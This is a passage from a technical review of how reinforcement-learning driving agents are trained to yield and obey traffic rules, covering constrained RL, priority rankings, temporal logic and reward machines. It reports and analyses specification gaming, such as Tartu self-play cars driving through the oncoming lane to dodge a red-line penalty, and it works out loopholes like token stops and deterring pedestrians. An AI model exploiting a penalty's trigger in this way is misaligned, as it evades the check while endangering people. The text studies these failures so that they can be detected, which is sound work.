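A designer who doesn't know how large the penalty should be can choose an acceptable rate of breaches and let training find the penalty. Researchers call this constrained reinforcement learning. If J(π) is the expected return of policy π and D(π) is its expected cost, such as the number of failures to yield per episode, the problem is to

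$$\text{maximise } J(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad D(\pi) \le \eta$$

where η is the cap. A common way to solve it is the Lagrangian method, which combines the two quantities:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\,\left[J(\pi) - \lambda\,(D(\pi) - \eta)\right]$$

The multiplier λ acts as the penalty for each breach. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current penalty and adjusting the penalty, for example by adding 100 × (D − η) to it. If the cap is 1%, the penalty is 10 points and the car fails to yield in 21% of episodes, the penalty rises to 30. If breaches then fall to 0.5%, it drops to 29.5. Ideally, the penalty settles at the level where the car just meets the cap.

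Capping violations at zero would come closest to encoding a duty to yield, but the penalty could then only rise. Each unavoidable violation would increase it, until the car crawled or stopped moving.

Another weakness of a cap on the average rate is that the agent can choose where to use up its allowance. A car permitted to fail to yield in 1% of cases gains most by failing where the waits are longest, perhaps outside a school. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes Feasible Actor Critic, a method that gives each state its own multiplier, so the penalty could be higher at the school.

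Li and Okhrin tested a cap on driving scenarios reconstructed from real traffic recordings. Their cost combines the probability of a collision with the estimated harm to everyone involved. On 75 scenarios that the agents had not trained on, they measured the average risk to other road users:

| How training treated the cost | Average risk to others |
|---|---|
| Ignored it | 0.398 |
| Subtracted it from the reward as an ordinary penalty | 0.158 |
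| Capped it at 0.6, full method | 0.071 |
| Capped it at 0.6, without extra replay of rare events | 0.165 |
| Capped it at 0.6, without a network that remembers earlier steps | 0.213 |

The full method did best, but the cap alone doesn't explain the improvement. Costs were close to zero at most steps, so Li and Okhrin replayed the rare risky moments more often during training. Without this extra replay, or without memory, the capped agents did no better than the one with an ordinary penalty. The results also varied widely between scenarios. A cap appears to help only if the agent sees enough of the events the cap is supposed to limit.

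Agents trained with a cap may also exceed it for much of their training, because λ rises only after they have gone over. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026), agents trained with the standard method exceeded the cap 47% to 90% of the time on three simulated car tasks. A faster-reacting way of adjusting λ reduced this to 21% to 50%. These violations hurt nobody in a simulator, but they would matter if a car were trained on real streets.

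### Ranking rules in order of priority

A large enough gain in time can outweigh a breach under a penalty or a multiplier, but not under a strict priority ordering. Such an ordering compares two policies on the most important objective first and on the next one only if they tie, as a dictionary sorts words by first letter and then by second. *LexiSafe* (2026) describes a training method that minimises several safety costs in order before it tries to increase the reward. It gives avoiding collisions and obeying traffic regulations as an example of costs that need ranking.

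Ranking requirements helps when an agent cannot satisfy all of them at once. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (2026) describes an experiment in a very simple world, where a toy car had to brake for pedestrians while keeping its total acceleration within a limit. The car learned by imitating a controller that collided in 18% of runs. It collided in 14% of runs when the two requirements had equal rank, and in none when braking for pedestrians ranked first.

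*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2026) tested a ranking of objectives in the more realistic CARLA simulator. The agent puts safety first, followed by risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort. It predicts a separate range of returns for each objective, discards the actions clearly worse for safety, then those clearly worse for risk, and continues down the list. In the heaviest traffic, it collided in 35% of test drives and completed 64% successfully. A similar agent trained on a weighted sum collided in 54% and completed 43%. The tests involved vehicles at intersections, but the ranking included no right-of-way rule.

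The agent discards an action only if it is worse by more than a set tolerance. Abouelazm and colleagues explain that under strict priority, a negligible gain in clearance from other vehicles would outweigh any amount of progress, and the car might never move. The same would happen if yielding ranked first, because driving towards a crossing always carries a slightly higher risk of a breach than staying put.

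When the researchers halved the tolerance from 0.4 to 0.2, collisions in the heaviest traffic fell from 51% to 35%. If the tolerance for yielding were one percentage point, a car could increase its risk of failing to yield by up to that amount to save even a tenth of a second.

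## How agents avoid the penalty without obeying the rule

Sisask and colleagues tested the cars they had trained by self-play on a map of Tartu, with every penalty set to the highest value used in training. The cars still ran red lights, ignored stop signs and sometimes drove over crosswalks in front of pedestrians. Larger penalties would not have corrected these faults, which had three causes. Some cars had found a way around a penalty (exploitation). Others had satisfied the penalty they trained on but failed a test that defined the same rule differently (mismatch). The reward had no penalty for stop signs or crosswalks (missing incentive).

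### Red lights in Tartu

Sisask and colleagues want to run their software on a real car in Tartu, Estonia, so they trained it on a detailed map with 436 km of lanes. Each training episode places 32 cars in a 200 m square, along with parked vehicles and pedestrians who cross on fixed paths. Traffic lights are off in half the episodes and change at random in the rest, with no colour lasting longer than ten seconds.

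The researchers then tested their models in CARLA, which has its own code for detecting violations. On one standard set of routes, the model they studied more closely ran red lights at well over a hundred times the rate of Gigaflow, the self-play system they had set out to reproduce. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, 2025) had trained Gigaflow on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving with what looks like nearly the same red-light penalty.

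Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of 110 red-light violations to find out what had gone wrong, and found that 18 (about 16%) were exploitation. A traffic light in their simulator is a coloured line across only the lane that enters the intersection, and a car loses points for crossing the line while it is red. In these 18 cases, the car moved into the oncoming lane, passed the end of the line and drove through on red without a penalty. With a sample of 110, the true share could be between about 11% and 24%.

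A rough calculation from the published reward shows why an agent can gain by using the oncoming lane instead of waiting. Driving against a lane's direction loses up to 0.025 points per tenth of a second, or 0.25 per second, assuming that the code measures direction relative to the lane the car is in. Waiting loses about 0.05 points per second, because it delays waypoints worth 0.25 points for every five seconds of driving. If oncoming traffic poses no risk, a car with the highest lane penalty gains from one second in the oncoming lane whenever that saves more than five seconds of waiting.

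Half the cars in training have a lane penalty no more than a tenth as large. For them, spending a second in the oncoming lane is worthwhile if it saves just half a second. All the cars share one neural network, so a habit that increases reward for the cars with low penalties may have carried over to the tests. The red-light penalty doesn't affect the comparison, because a car that waits and a car that takes the detour both avoid it.

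The other 84% of violations, about 92 cases, seem to come from a mismatch between the training penalty and CARLA's definition of a violation. In these cases, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light changed from green through yellow to red. In training, a car loses points if its outline touches the stop line while the light is red. According to Sisask and colleagues, CARLA counts a violation if the car is not yet fully inside the intersection when the light turns red, even if it has passed the line. If the rule is that drivers must not cross the stop line on red, these cars obeyed it.

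CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* multiplies a route's score by 0.70 for each red light a car runs, so two disputed violations would reduce an otherwise perfect drive to 49%. Gigaflow had similar problems on a smaller scale. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attribute 16% of its few infractions in CARLA to "fuzzy" checks for stop signs and red lights.

Other training systems define the violation differently. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-play simulator from the company Applied Intuition that registers a violation when the area a car sweeps through during a time step crosses the stop line on red. The rule in CaRL refers to entering the intersection while the car's light is red. The table applies all four definitions to the two situations from Tartu.

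| Definition | Light turns red after the car has passed the line but before it is fully inside the intersection | Car passes a red line through the oncoming lane |
|---|---|---|
| Sisask and colleagues, in training | No violation | No violation |
| CARLA, as Sisask and colleagues describe it | Violation | Violation |
| Jaeger and colleagues | Depends on where the intersection begins | Violation, if the code still links the light to the car |
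| Wu and colleagues | No violation | Violation only if the stop line also spans the oncoming lane |

Sisask and colleagues suggest also deducting points when a car drives through the intersection on red, whichever lane it uses. This would close the gap by bringing CARLA's stricter definition into training. Taken literally, however, it would also penalise a car that entered on green and was still inside when the light changed. To avoid that, the code could record the light's colour when a car enters the intersection from any lane. It would then need to work out which light applies to a car in the wrong lane, perhaps from its planned route.

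It is unclear why Gigaflow avoided the problem. Its designers limited red lights to ten seconds so that a car facing a substantial penalty would never gain by running one to reach its goal faster, but the Tartu study used the same limit. Short waits remove the reason to accept the penalty, though a car can still gain by taking a detour that loses less than waiting. Gigaflow also had about ten times as many parameters as the Tartu model and trained on altered versions of CARLA's maps, and either difference may have helped.

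### Rules without a penalty

The Tartu map stores stop signs and yield signs as the same kind of line. Yield signs are much more common in the city, so Sisask and colleagues treated all these lines as yield signs and gave no penalty for driving over them. They say they couldn't tell exactly what Gigaflow had done. The main text of the Gigaflow paper mentions penalties for running stop signs, but its appendix describes only a penalty for crossing a stop line at a red light.

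CARLA does require cars to stop at stop signs. Sisask and colleagues watched 117 violations and sorted them by what the car had done:

| What happened at the stop sign | Share of violations |
|---|---|
| There were no other vehicles, or none that the car needed to interact with | 62% |
| The car stopped to yield, but before or after the sign | 24% |
| The car did not stop and created a dangerous situation | 14% |

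Most of these cases were acceptable responses to a yield sign. Only the 14% were clearly failures under either sign. Looking for a loophole would not have helped, because the cars had no stop-sign penalty to avoid. The remedy is to separate the two kinds of sign on the map and then add a stop-sign penalty.

The researchers also tested whether the cars had learned to yield at these lines without a penalty. They built 63 encounters in which one car approached on a main road and another on a side road with a stop line, timed so that the cars would collide if both kept a constant speed. None collided, but the car on the side road, which had the duty to yield, gave way in only 41% of encounters. The car on the main road gave way in the other 59%. With only 63 encounters, this split is consistent with either car being equally likely to yield.

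They then ran the same encounters with the stop lines hidden from the cars. This changed who yielded in one of the 63 encounters, where the car on the side road yielded only when its line was hidden. The cars had apparently learned to avoid each other from their positions and speeds. They could have used the lines as a convention for who goes first, much as Chen and colleagues' robots, without any penalty, settled on a side for passing, but they developed no such convention.

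At crosswalks, the cars yielded more often than would be expected from the reward. Sisask and colleagues placed a waiting pedestrian beside the road in 64 scenarios, and the car stopped in 39% of them. When they made the pedestrian cross on a fixed path, the car stopped before the crosswalk in 14% of cases, drove across behind the pedestrian in 71% and drove across in front in 15%. The yielding rate is 85% if the first two outcomes both count as yielding.

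That count fits the reasoning in *Wishart v Macdonald*, which allows a driver to cross once the pedestrian is out of the way. But the cars also lost points for collisions, and passing behind someone is a good way to avoid hitting them. The 39% for waiting pedestrians is harder to explain by collision avoidance alone. But pedestrians in training stepped into the road at crosswalks and elsewhere, so a car may have learned that a small object beside the road can move into its path. Repeating the scenarios without the crosswalk would show whether the marking made any difference, but the researchers report no such test.

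Where the reward did contain a penalty, its size affected behaviour. In the last tenth of training, pairs of cars that both had a collision coefficient below 0.1 made up 1% of pairs but 8% of collisions between cars. One of the cars had a coefficient that low in 49% of collisions, but in just under a fifth of pairs. Cars rewarded for driving slightly to one side of the lane centre also did so.

Sisask and colleagues do not report how the red-light coefficient affected the cars' behaviour. Comparing results across coefficients would help show whether the cars were exploiting the penalty. If they were, fewer cars should drive straight over a red line as the coefficient rises, but detours through the oncoming lane should not become rarer and may become more common.

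They suggest a new penalty for passing pedestrians who are waiting to cross. For stop lines, they say they have "yet to come up with a general algorithm" for determining whether a car yielded. In their own 63 encounters, the starting positions guaranteed a collision unless someone gave way, so the car that went second had usually yielded, but in ordinary traffic that car may simply have been farther away. They mention human driving data as another option, citing *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026).

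### Gaps in the Leeds trigger

A car can also avoid the zebra-crossing penalty in Leeds without yielding, because the code checks only once, as the car enters the 5 m zone, and ignores a pedestrian more than 3 m from the kerb. The cases below are calculations from the published trigger, and Wang and colleagues did not report observing them.

#### A miss

Suppose a car enters the zone at 2 m/s while a pedestrian, walking straight towards the crossing at 1.4 m/s, is 3.2 m from the kerb. The pedestrian is 20 cm too far away to trigger the penalty. When the car reaches the crossing 2.5 s later, the pedestrian has walked 3.5 m and is 30 cm into the road. The car has failed to give precedence but receives no penalty unless it also hits the pedestrian. It could easily have stopped, since braking from 2 m/s at 2 m/s² takes only one metre.

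At a constant speed, this can happen only to a car travelling below about 2.3 m/s. If a pedestrian starts more than 3 m from the kerb, a faster car reaches the crossing before they reach the road. That makes the gap fairly narrow in Leeds, where each episode has one car and nothing else for it to slow down for. The gap would be much wider in ordinary traffic, where a car could enter the zone while nobody is near, queue there for 20 seconds, and then drive off as somebody steps onto the crossing.

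The designer could repair this by checking at every step until the car reaches the crossing and deducting the 30 points at most once. In the first example, the pedestrian comes within 3 m of the kerb about 0.14 s after the car enters the zone, so the car would incur the penalty. But this check would also wrongly penalize a car that entered the zone at the same moment and stopped to let the pedestrian cross.

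#### A false alarm

The original trigger already produces false alarms of this kind. Suppose a car enters the zone at 3 m/s while a pedestrian is 2 m from the kerb, and brakes at 2 m/s². It needs

$$\frac{3^2}{2 \times 2} = 2.25\ \text{m}$$

to stop, so it comes to rest 2.75 m short of the crossing. It can wait there until the pedestrian has crossed, which is what the law asks, and still lose 30 points. To avoid the penalty, it would have to stop more than 5 m away or delay entering the zone until the pedestrian had gone.

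Shrinking the zone would reduce these false alarms, but the car in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* learned to break the rules when its designers shortened similar distances. The designer could instead delay the penalty and cancel it if the car stops before the crossing. CaRL does roughly this for stop signs, counting a violation only if the car passes the sign without first slowing to 0 m/s.

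Cancelling the penalty when the car stops gives the agent an incentive to stop for an instant and then drive across in front of the pedestrian. A car that brakes from 3 m/s to a standstill at 2 m/s² and immediately accelerates back at the same rate loses 1.5 s. If the Leeds reward measures time in seconds, this stop lowers the arrival reward by 0.75 points before discounting but avoids the 30-point penalty.

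Wu and colleagues guard against token stops at stop signs by requiring the car to stay below a set speed for a randomly chosen time, so the agent can't learn one shortest stop that always works. At a zebra crossing, the code would also need to check where the pedestrian is, because no waiting time, fixed or random, is enough by itself. A pedestrian setting off from the kerb needs 2.5 s to cross the lane, so a car that waited for one second could pass the test and still cut in front.

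#### Influence over the pedestrian

Whether the penalty applies depends partly on the pedestrian's position, which the car can influence. Suppose a car is 25 m from the crossing and travelling at 10 m/s, while a pedestrian is 4.4 m from the kerb. The car will enter the zone in two seconds. If the pedestrian walks at 1.4 m/s, they will then be 1.6 m from the kerb, and the car will lose 30 points. If they see the car and slow to 0.6 m/s, they will still be 3.2 m from the kerb, and the car will lose nothing.

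The Leeds pedestrian has a reason to slow down because it is also a learning agent and loses 40 points in a collision. Suppose it can cross ahead of the car and arrive at 10 s, with a probability p of being hit, or let the car pass and arrive safely at 12 s. Ignoring discounting and the smaller terms in its reward, going first is worth 35 − 75p points and waiting is worth 34, so waiting is better if p is above 1.3%. Discounting, with steps of a tenth of a second, raises this threshold to about 6%. A car that creates a modest risk of collision could therefore keep the pedestrian from triggering the penalty.

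Some of the Leeds cars drove assertively. In an example where the real driver had gone first, the car with only motor limits crossed earlier and faster than the driver had. Cars in the full model drove the same way when they went first. But arriving early earns more points, and cars in the full model usually let the pedestrian go first, so this does not show that the cars had learned to intimidate pedestrians.

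A designer could detect this influence by rerunning each episode without the car and penalising the car if its presence delayed the pedestrian. That would catch the car in the example, but it would give other cars a reason to speed up. Suppose a pedestrian is 3.5 m from the kerb and will reach it in 2.5 s, while a car is 20 m from the crossing. The car has to average 8 m/s to reach the crossing before the pedestrian reaches the kerb. If it is travelling at 6 m/s, it can avoid delaying the pedestrian by either slowing down or accelerating, and accelerating brings the arrival reward sooner. The designer would therefore also have to limit the car's approach speed.

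Comparing the two runs could also produce false alarms. A careful pedestrian may pause at the kerb to check that a car has stopped, and the car would be penalised for the delay even though it had done nothing wrong.

### How to detect exploitation

An agent that exploits the penalty's trigger looks successful in its training records because it receives fewer penalties, just as it would if it obeyed the rule. To tell the two behaviors apart, a designer needs evidence that does not come from the trigger.

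#### Moving the boundaries

One test is to move the boundary and retrain the agent. In Leeds, the designer could move the pedestrian boundary from 3 m to 4 m from the kerb and compare the pedestrian's distance from the kerb each time a car enters the zone. If the distances cluster just above 3 m in one model and just above 4 m in the other, the cars have learned the boundary. If the cars in both models wait for the pedestrian to cross, they have learned something much closer to yielding.

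In a quicker version, the designer plots the distances for the existing model, without retraining it, and looks for a cluster just outside the boundary. Some cars will be there by chance, so the designer compares the plot with one from a model trained without the yielding penalty.

The designer has to move the boundary that the agent exploits, which may not be the obvious one. Moving the Tartu stop line a metre forwards would still have let the cars drive around it in the oncoming lane. Extending it across the whole road would have blocked that detour and shown whether the cars then stopped.

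#### A second, independent checker

A checker that defines the rule differently from the training penalty can expose violations the penalty misses, as CARLA's did for the Tartu cars. If Sisask and colleagues had counted violations only with their own red lines, they would have counted the drives through the oncoming lane as lawful.

Using one check for both training and evaluation is convenient but removes this protection. In TerraZero, the code that detects violations supplies both the penalty and the simulator's own evaluation figures, so a violation it misses is neither penalized nor counted. Wu and colleagues also tested their driver on outside benchmarks, and it scored 94.19 out of 100 on a standard set of nuPlan scenarios, the highest among the planners they compared. But Cusumano-Towner and colleagues point out that nuPlan's scoring ignores red-light violations, so a high score there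 doesn't show that a driver stops at red lights.

The Tartu results also show that a second checker can create a lot of work. For every case of exploitation, CARLA flagged about five that came from the difference in definitions, and the researchers had to watch the recordings to tell the two kinds apart.

Designers can exploit a checker as well. CARLA reports that entrants in its driving competition discovered that they could score higher by ending a drive partway along the route. The score multiplied the share of the route completed by a factor for each infraction. If a car would run n red lights, evenly spaced along the full route, and stops after a share x of it, its expected score is roughly

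$$x \times 0.7^{\,nx}$$

With n = 5, finishing the route scores 0.17, while stopping after 56% scores 0.21. In March 2025 the organisers replaced this exponential penalty with a linear one to remove the advantage of stopping early. An evaluation used to choose between models gradually becomes another target for optimisation, so it is worth keeping at least one checker out of model selection.

#### Hiding the markings

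If an agent obeys a road marking, removing the marking should change what it does. Testing this requires only a second run of each scenario, as in the stop-line experiment in Tartu. Removing the lines there made a difference in one of 63 encounters. The lines could still affect up to about 9% of such encounters, at the 95% confidence level, but they clearly did not usually determine who yielded.

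Hiding a marking from the agent shows whether the agent uses it, but not whether it uses it as intended. A car that drives round the end of a red line to avoid the penalty also has to see the line, so it would probably behave differently if the line were hidden. The designer therefore still has to look at how the behaviour changes.

Replacing the other road users also helps. Both cars in the stop-line encounters came from the same self-play training, and they may have avoided collisions because each had learned to expect the other's behaviour. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* that self-play drivers with a simple reward hardly ever caused collisions among copies of themselves. Among cars controlled by a standard rule-based traffic model, their collision rate was about ten times as high, and further training did not steadily reduce it. A car that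 ignores its duty to yield may therefore look safe when it is tested only with cars that make room for it.

#### Watching the recordings

The most direct test is to watch what the agents do, though this is slow. Sisask and colleagues used it to separate exploitation from mismatch at red lights, and discovered that most stop-sign violations happened when there was nobody to yield to. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues repeatedly trained Gigaflow, watched videos of its collisions and departures from the road, and corrected the simulator errors they found. Many of the remaining departures came from gaps in the map between neighbouring lanes, some less than a millimetre wide.

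To find violations that the training code fails to flag, the designer should watch a random sample of drives that drew no penalty, as well as the flagged violations. If 2% of the unpenalized drives contain the same trick, a sample of about 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. For a rarer trick, the designer can narrow the search to situations where breaking the rule would save the most time, such as when a car reaches a light that has just turned red and the oncoming lane is empty.

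## Judging the whole manoeuvre instead of one moment

A duty to yield lasts from when it arises until it is discharged, but the Leeds code checks for a breach only once, which causes misses and false alarms. Other methods follow the whole encounter or control what the agent may do at each stage.

### Writing the rule in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about the order and timing of events. Manas and colleagues describe how researchers have used it to encode German motorway rules and, later, right of way at urban intersections. A simple yielding rule for a zebra crossing over one lane is

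$$G\big((P \wedge B) \Rightarrow (B \; U \; \neg P)\big)$$

P is true while a pedestrian is on the crossing in the car's lane, and B is true while the car has not yet reached the crossing. The symbol ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and ⇒ means "if ... then". U means "until", and G ("globally") means that the rest of the formula must hold at every moment. In words, whenever a pedestrian is in the lane and the car is still before the crossing, the car must stay before the crossing until the pedestrian has left the lane.

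The part before the arrow specifies when the duty begins, and the part after it specifies how the car fulfils it. A car that stops for an instant and then drives across in front of the pedestrian breaks this rule, while a car that waits 2 m from the crossing keeps it. Strictly, "until" also requires the pedestrian to leave the lane eventually, so a car still waiting when the episode ends would count as breaking the rule. A weaker version of "until" avoids this false alarm.

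The formula is only true or false. A robustness score also measures how far a manoeuvre is from the border between the two, and it is positive for compliance and negative for violations. In the invented example below, the pedestrian crosses a 3.5 m lane at 1.4 m/s. The score for P is the pedestrian's distance inside the lane, measured from the nearer edge, and the score for B is the car's distance from the crossing.

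| Time | Pedestrian's distance inside the lane (P) | Car that stops (B) | Car that drives on (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | −0.5 m | 6 m | 6 m |
| 1 s | 0.9 m | 3 m | 2 m |
| 2 s | 1.2 m | 2 m | −2 m |
| 3 s | −0.2 m | 2 m | −6 m |
| 4 s | −1.6 m | 2 m | −10 m |

Fixed rules combine these scores. "Not" reverses a score's sign, and "and" takes the smaller of two scores. "If X then Y" reverses the sign of X's score and takes the larger of the result and Y's score. "Always" takes the lowest score over time. For "B until not P", the code checks each moment at which the waiting could end. It takes the smaller of the score for "not P" at that moment and the lowest score for B before it, then keeps the highest result across all those moments.

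For the car that stops, the best moment to end the waiting is 4 s. The pedestrian is then 1.6 m outside the lane and the car has stayed at least 2 m back, so the score is 1.6. The other car scores −0.9, because the duty begins at 1 s and the car enters the crossing before the pedestrian has left.

The −0.9 is the distance to the nearest lawful alternative, in which the pedestrian is 0.9 m further back, still on the pavement. A car trained on such scores can therefore raise its score by keeping pedestrians off the road. If it approaches so fast that the pedestrian stays 0.5 m from the lane, the duty to yield never begins and the car scores 0.5, the same as a car that lets the pedestrian cross but stops only 0.5 m short of the crossing.

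Logicians call the fast car's compliance vacuous because the condition of the "if ... then" rule never comes true. Unlike the Leeds trigger, the formula doesn't reward token stops or lucky timing, but an agent can still avoid the penalty by preventing the onset.

### Training on robustness scores

Software that plans a car's path a few seconds ahead may detect a violation too late to avoid it. At 50 km/h, a two-second plan covers 28 m, but a car braking at 3 m/s² needs 32 m to stop. In *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025) used robustness scores to look further ahead. They trained a network to predict the total reward that would follow from each state, and a conventional planner then chose paths leading to states with high predicted rewards.

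They trained it separately on three German motorway rules: keeping a safe distance, not driving faster than traffic on the left, and staying in the rightmost lane at a no-overtaking sign. None of these rules concerns pedestrians, but the third has a similar timing problem. A car that is halfway past a long truck when it reaches the sign has no lawful option left, even though it had broken no rule until then.

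Because the robustness scores were added up over the remaining steps, the predicted value fell as the car neared its destination. To counter this, Huang and colleagues added a reward for progress, weighted 8 against 10 for robustness. A car at a zebra crossing could have the same incentive to linger, since it would keep scoring well if it stayed stopped after the pedestrian had gone.

In their example, the predicted value began to fall about 70 m before the sign, compared with 50 m for a planner without learning. It also fell earlier in the left lane, where the car has further to move. However, the planner could detect the sign only within 50 m, while the network received the sign's distance from up to 100 m away, so some of the improvement may come from the longer range. The researchers present training curves and maps of predicted values but no violation rates, so it is hard to say how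 much the method improved compliance.

### An automaton that remembers the duty

*On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) defines a reward machine as a finite set of states, with rules for which events move the machine between them and a reward for each move. The agent observes its surroundings and the machine's current state, which supplies the history that the traffic rule refers to.

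A machine for yielding needs four states:

| Current state | Event | Next state | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | The pedestrian steps into the lane while the car is before the crossing | Duty owed | 0 |
| Duty owed | The pedestrian leaves the lane | Discharged | 0 |
| Duty owed | The car enters the crossing | Breached | −30 |
| Discharged or breached | The car leaves the crossing behind | No duty | 0 |

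If a pedestrian turns back into the lane, the machine returns from "discharged" to "duty owed". If there are several pedestrians, each needs a separate machine. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues allow this by running the machines in parallel and adding up their rewards.

This machine penalises a manoeuvre at the moment it breaks the formula. The designer can also attach a second penalty to the "breached" state, for example if the car then fails to stop clear of the pedestrian, so that the car still has a reason to brake after losing the first 30 points.

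Agents can also learn a task much more easily if they remember which stage they have reached. In one experiment by Gómez Ruiz and colleagues, an agent had to find a key and then open a door. On the largest grid, agents with a reward machine earned an average of 0.98 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.20 for agents without one.

However, rewards for intermediate stages can give the agent a reason to stop halfway. In another experiment, a cart balancing a pole had to visit region A, then move to region B and stay there. It earned 1 point per step at first, 2 after reaching A and 10 in B. Some agents reached A and never left, collecting about 800 points per episode instead of a possible 3,000. The researchers added a second machine that ended the episode if the cart stayed on A's side for too long, and all ten training runs then learned the full task. The yielding machine doesn't create this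 incentive to stop halfway, because it gives no reward for reaching "duty owed" or "discharged".

A plain reward machine also has no clock. In *About Time*, Roy, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) give the example of a car that must slow down for three seconds to let a pedestrian cross. They add clocks that events can reset, and let each transition depend on the clocks' values. At a zebra crossing, a clock could start when the pedestrian steps out, and the penalty could apply only to cars that enter after the first second, since a driver might not have had time to react before then.

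An agent would then gain by entering after 0.9 seconds. One of the learning methods that Roy and colleagues tested favours delays very close to whole numbers, where the time limits in their machines lie, and it often earned more on tasks with long delays. Adding a clock can therefore lead an agent to skirt a boundary in time instead of one in space. The designer could limit this problem by granting the excuse only if the car was approaching slowly and had already started to brake.

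### Checking whether the car begins to slow

Dagda and colleagues specified in detail when the duty to yield begins, but checked only the first moment of the car's yielding. In their system, a vision-language model that stays fixed during training turns each camera image into a list of facts, such as whether a pedestrian is waiting to cross. Logical rules then determine whether the car has to yield.

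Their version of Rule H2 covers people crossing or waiting to cross at a junction where the car is turning, pedestrians at zebra crossings, pedestrians and cyclists at parallel crossings, and pedestrians at signal-controlled crossings when the car faces a red light. A simple model of the car's motion projects each possible action a short way ahead. The action scores 0 if nobody is there to yield to, +1 if the car starts to slow when it should, and −1 if it doesn't.

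The driving model first learned to imitate an automated expert, using a dataset of about 20,000 images from CARLA. In the second stage it proposed four actions for each image, and training made the better-scoring ones more likely. The researchers compared three variants of this second stage, called GRPO, GDPO and Dr. GRPO, which scale the comparisons differently. Dr. GRPO also omits a penalty for moving away from the imitation-trained model. They tested the results on about 3,600 images that the models had not seen in training:

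| Result | Imitation only | GRPO | GDPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yielding score (−1 to +1) | −1.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Safe-speed score | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Following-distance score | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Overall pass rate | 92.9% | 97.3% | 97.4% | 97.6% |
| Average throttle error | 47.4% | 21.2% | 20.8% | 19.2% |

The model trained only by imitation failed every yielding check. Its throttle error was also very large, so it had copied the expert's speed control badly in general. Since it still passed 92.9% of checks overall, yielding checks can have made up only a small part of the test.

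The yielding reward may account for less of the improvement in yielding than it appears to. When Dagda and colleagues retrained Dr. GRPO without the yielding check in its reward, yielding violations rose from 0% to 6.1%. But yielding violations also rose to 5.4% without the speed check and to 4.4% without the following-distance check, with the yielding check still in place. Dagda and colleagues conclude that each rule mainly trains its own behaviour. The yielding figures fit at least as well with the explanation that all three rules reward slowing down and so partly train the same behaviour.

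Dr. GRPO braked in 38.7% of straight-road decisions and accelerated in 4%, while the other two variants braked in about 30% and accelerated in about 10%. The researchers interpret this as a more conservative style that helps the car satisfy the rules. However, a model that brakes more often everywhere could also pass the yielding check without detecting the pedestrian.

A rough calculation suggests that most of the extra braking had little to do with yielding. If the overall pass rate counts images, the yielding rule applied to at most 7.1% of them, or about 250. GRPO and GDPO failed 10% to 14% of those cases, so Dr. GRPO needed to brake in at most about 35 more images to pass them all. That is 1% of the test set, but braking on straight roads rose by almost nine percentage points. The other rules don't explain the rise either, because GDPO scored the same as Dr. GRPO on speed and following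 distance.

None of this proves that the extra braking was unnecessary. Dr. GRPO's throttle was slightly closer to the expert's than the other two variants' were, which suggests that the expert was also slowing in some of these images. To settle the question, the researchers would have to report how often each model braked when no rule required it to, because a model that had learned to yield would brake more only when there was somebody to yield to.

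Even a perfect score would not show whether the car yields. Suppose a car is 20 m from a crossing, travelling at 10 m/s, and brakes at only 0.5 m/s². It is slowing at every check, but it reaches the crossing at 8.9 m/s. The designer could require enough braking to stop before the crossing, but would still have to let the car drive for several seconds to see whether it waits.

As in TerraZero, the same checks produce both the training reward and the test score, so a pedestrian the vision-language model overlooks affects neither.

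### Searching for encounters that break the rule

*Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* describes a way to give an agent more practice in the encounters it handles worst. During training, a search algorithm adjusts the movements of a second ship until the learning ship breaks a rule, trying up to 320 versions of each scenario. The learning ship then practises on the scenarios in which it broke a rule. The second ship must also obey the rules, so that the learning ship's violation cannot be the result of the second ship breaking them.

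The rule covers the whole manoeuvre. Once an encounter has lasted 60 seconds, the ship that must give way has 75 seconds to turn by at least 20° and 150 seconds, counted from the same moment, to get off the collision course. The code can therefore take up to 210 seconds, or 14 time steps, to detect a violation and apply the penalty. A network with memory of earlier steps helps the agent link the late penalty to the actions that led to it.

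The researchers measure vacuous compliance separately. If no duty has arisen, the search tries to create one, and if a duty has arisen, it tries to make the ship break it. They compared a ship that practised on random encounters with ships trained using three different search algorithms:

| Result | Random training, ordinary test | Search-based training, ordinary test | Random training, hard test | Search-based training, hard test |
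|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complied, including cases with no duty | 95.7% | 96.3–96.6% | 57.6% | 86.7–86.8% |
| Had a duty to give way | 21.0% | 33.1–37.6% | 66.1% | 47.1–49.8% |
| Complied when it had a duty | 78.3% | 89.2–90.0% | 35.9% | 71.7–73.3% |

In the ordinary test, the search halved the failure rate when the ship had a duty (third row), although the two kinds of training look almost equally good in the first row. Ships trained with the search also got into more encounters that created a duty, so the share of all voyages with a violation fell only from 4.3% to about 3.5%. The hard test somewhat overstates the benefit, because its scenarios came from the collections that the search had built for training.

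Better compliance also reduced the share of voyages that reached the goal, from 75% to about 45% in the ordinary test. The researchers describe this as a trade-off between following the rules and reaching the goal, and their examples show the ships making wider detours. A car that stopped for every pedestrian but often failed to reach its destination would have a similar problem.

Falsification finds cases where the agent breaks the formula, so it can't show that the formula differs from the law. If the formula had been "do not cross the painted red line", a search would have classified the Tartu cars in the oncoming lane as compliant. The search could still have helped by producing many more of these detours for the researchers to watch.

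### Allowing only lawful actions

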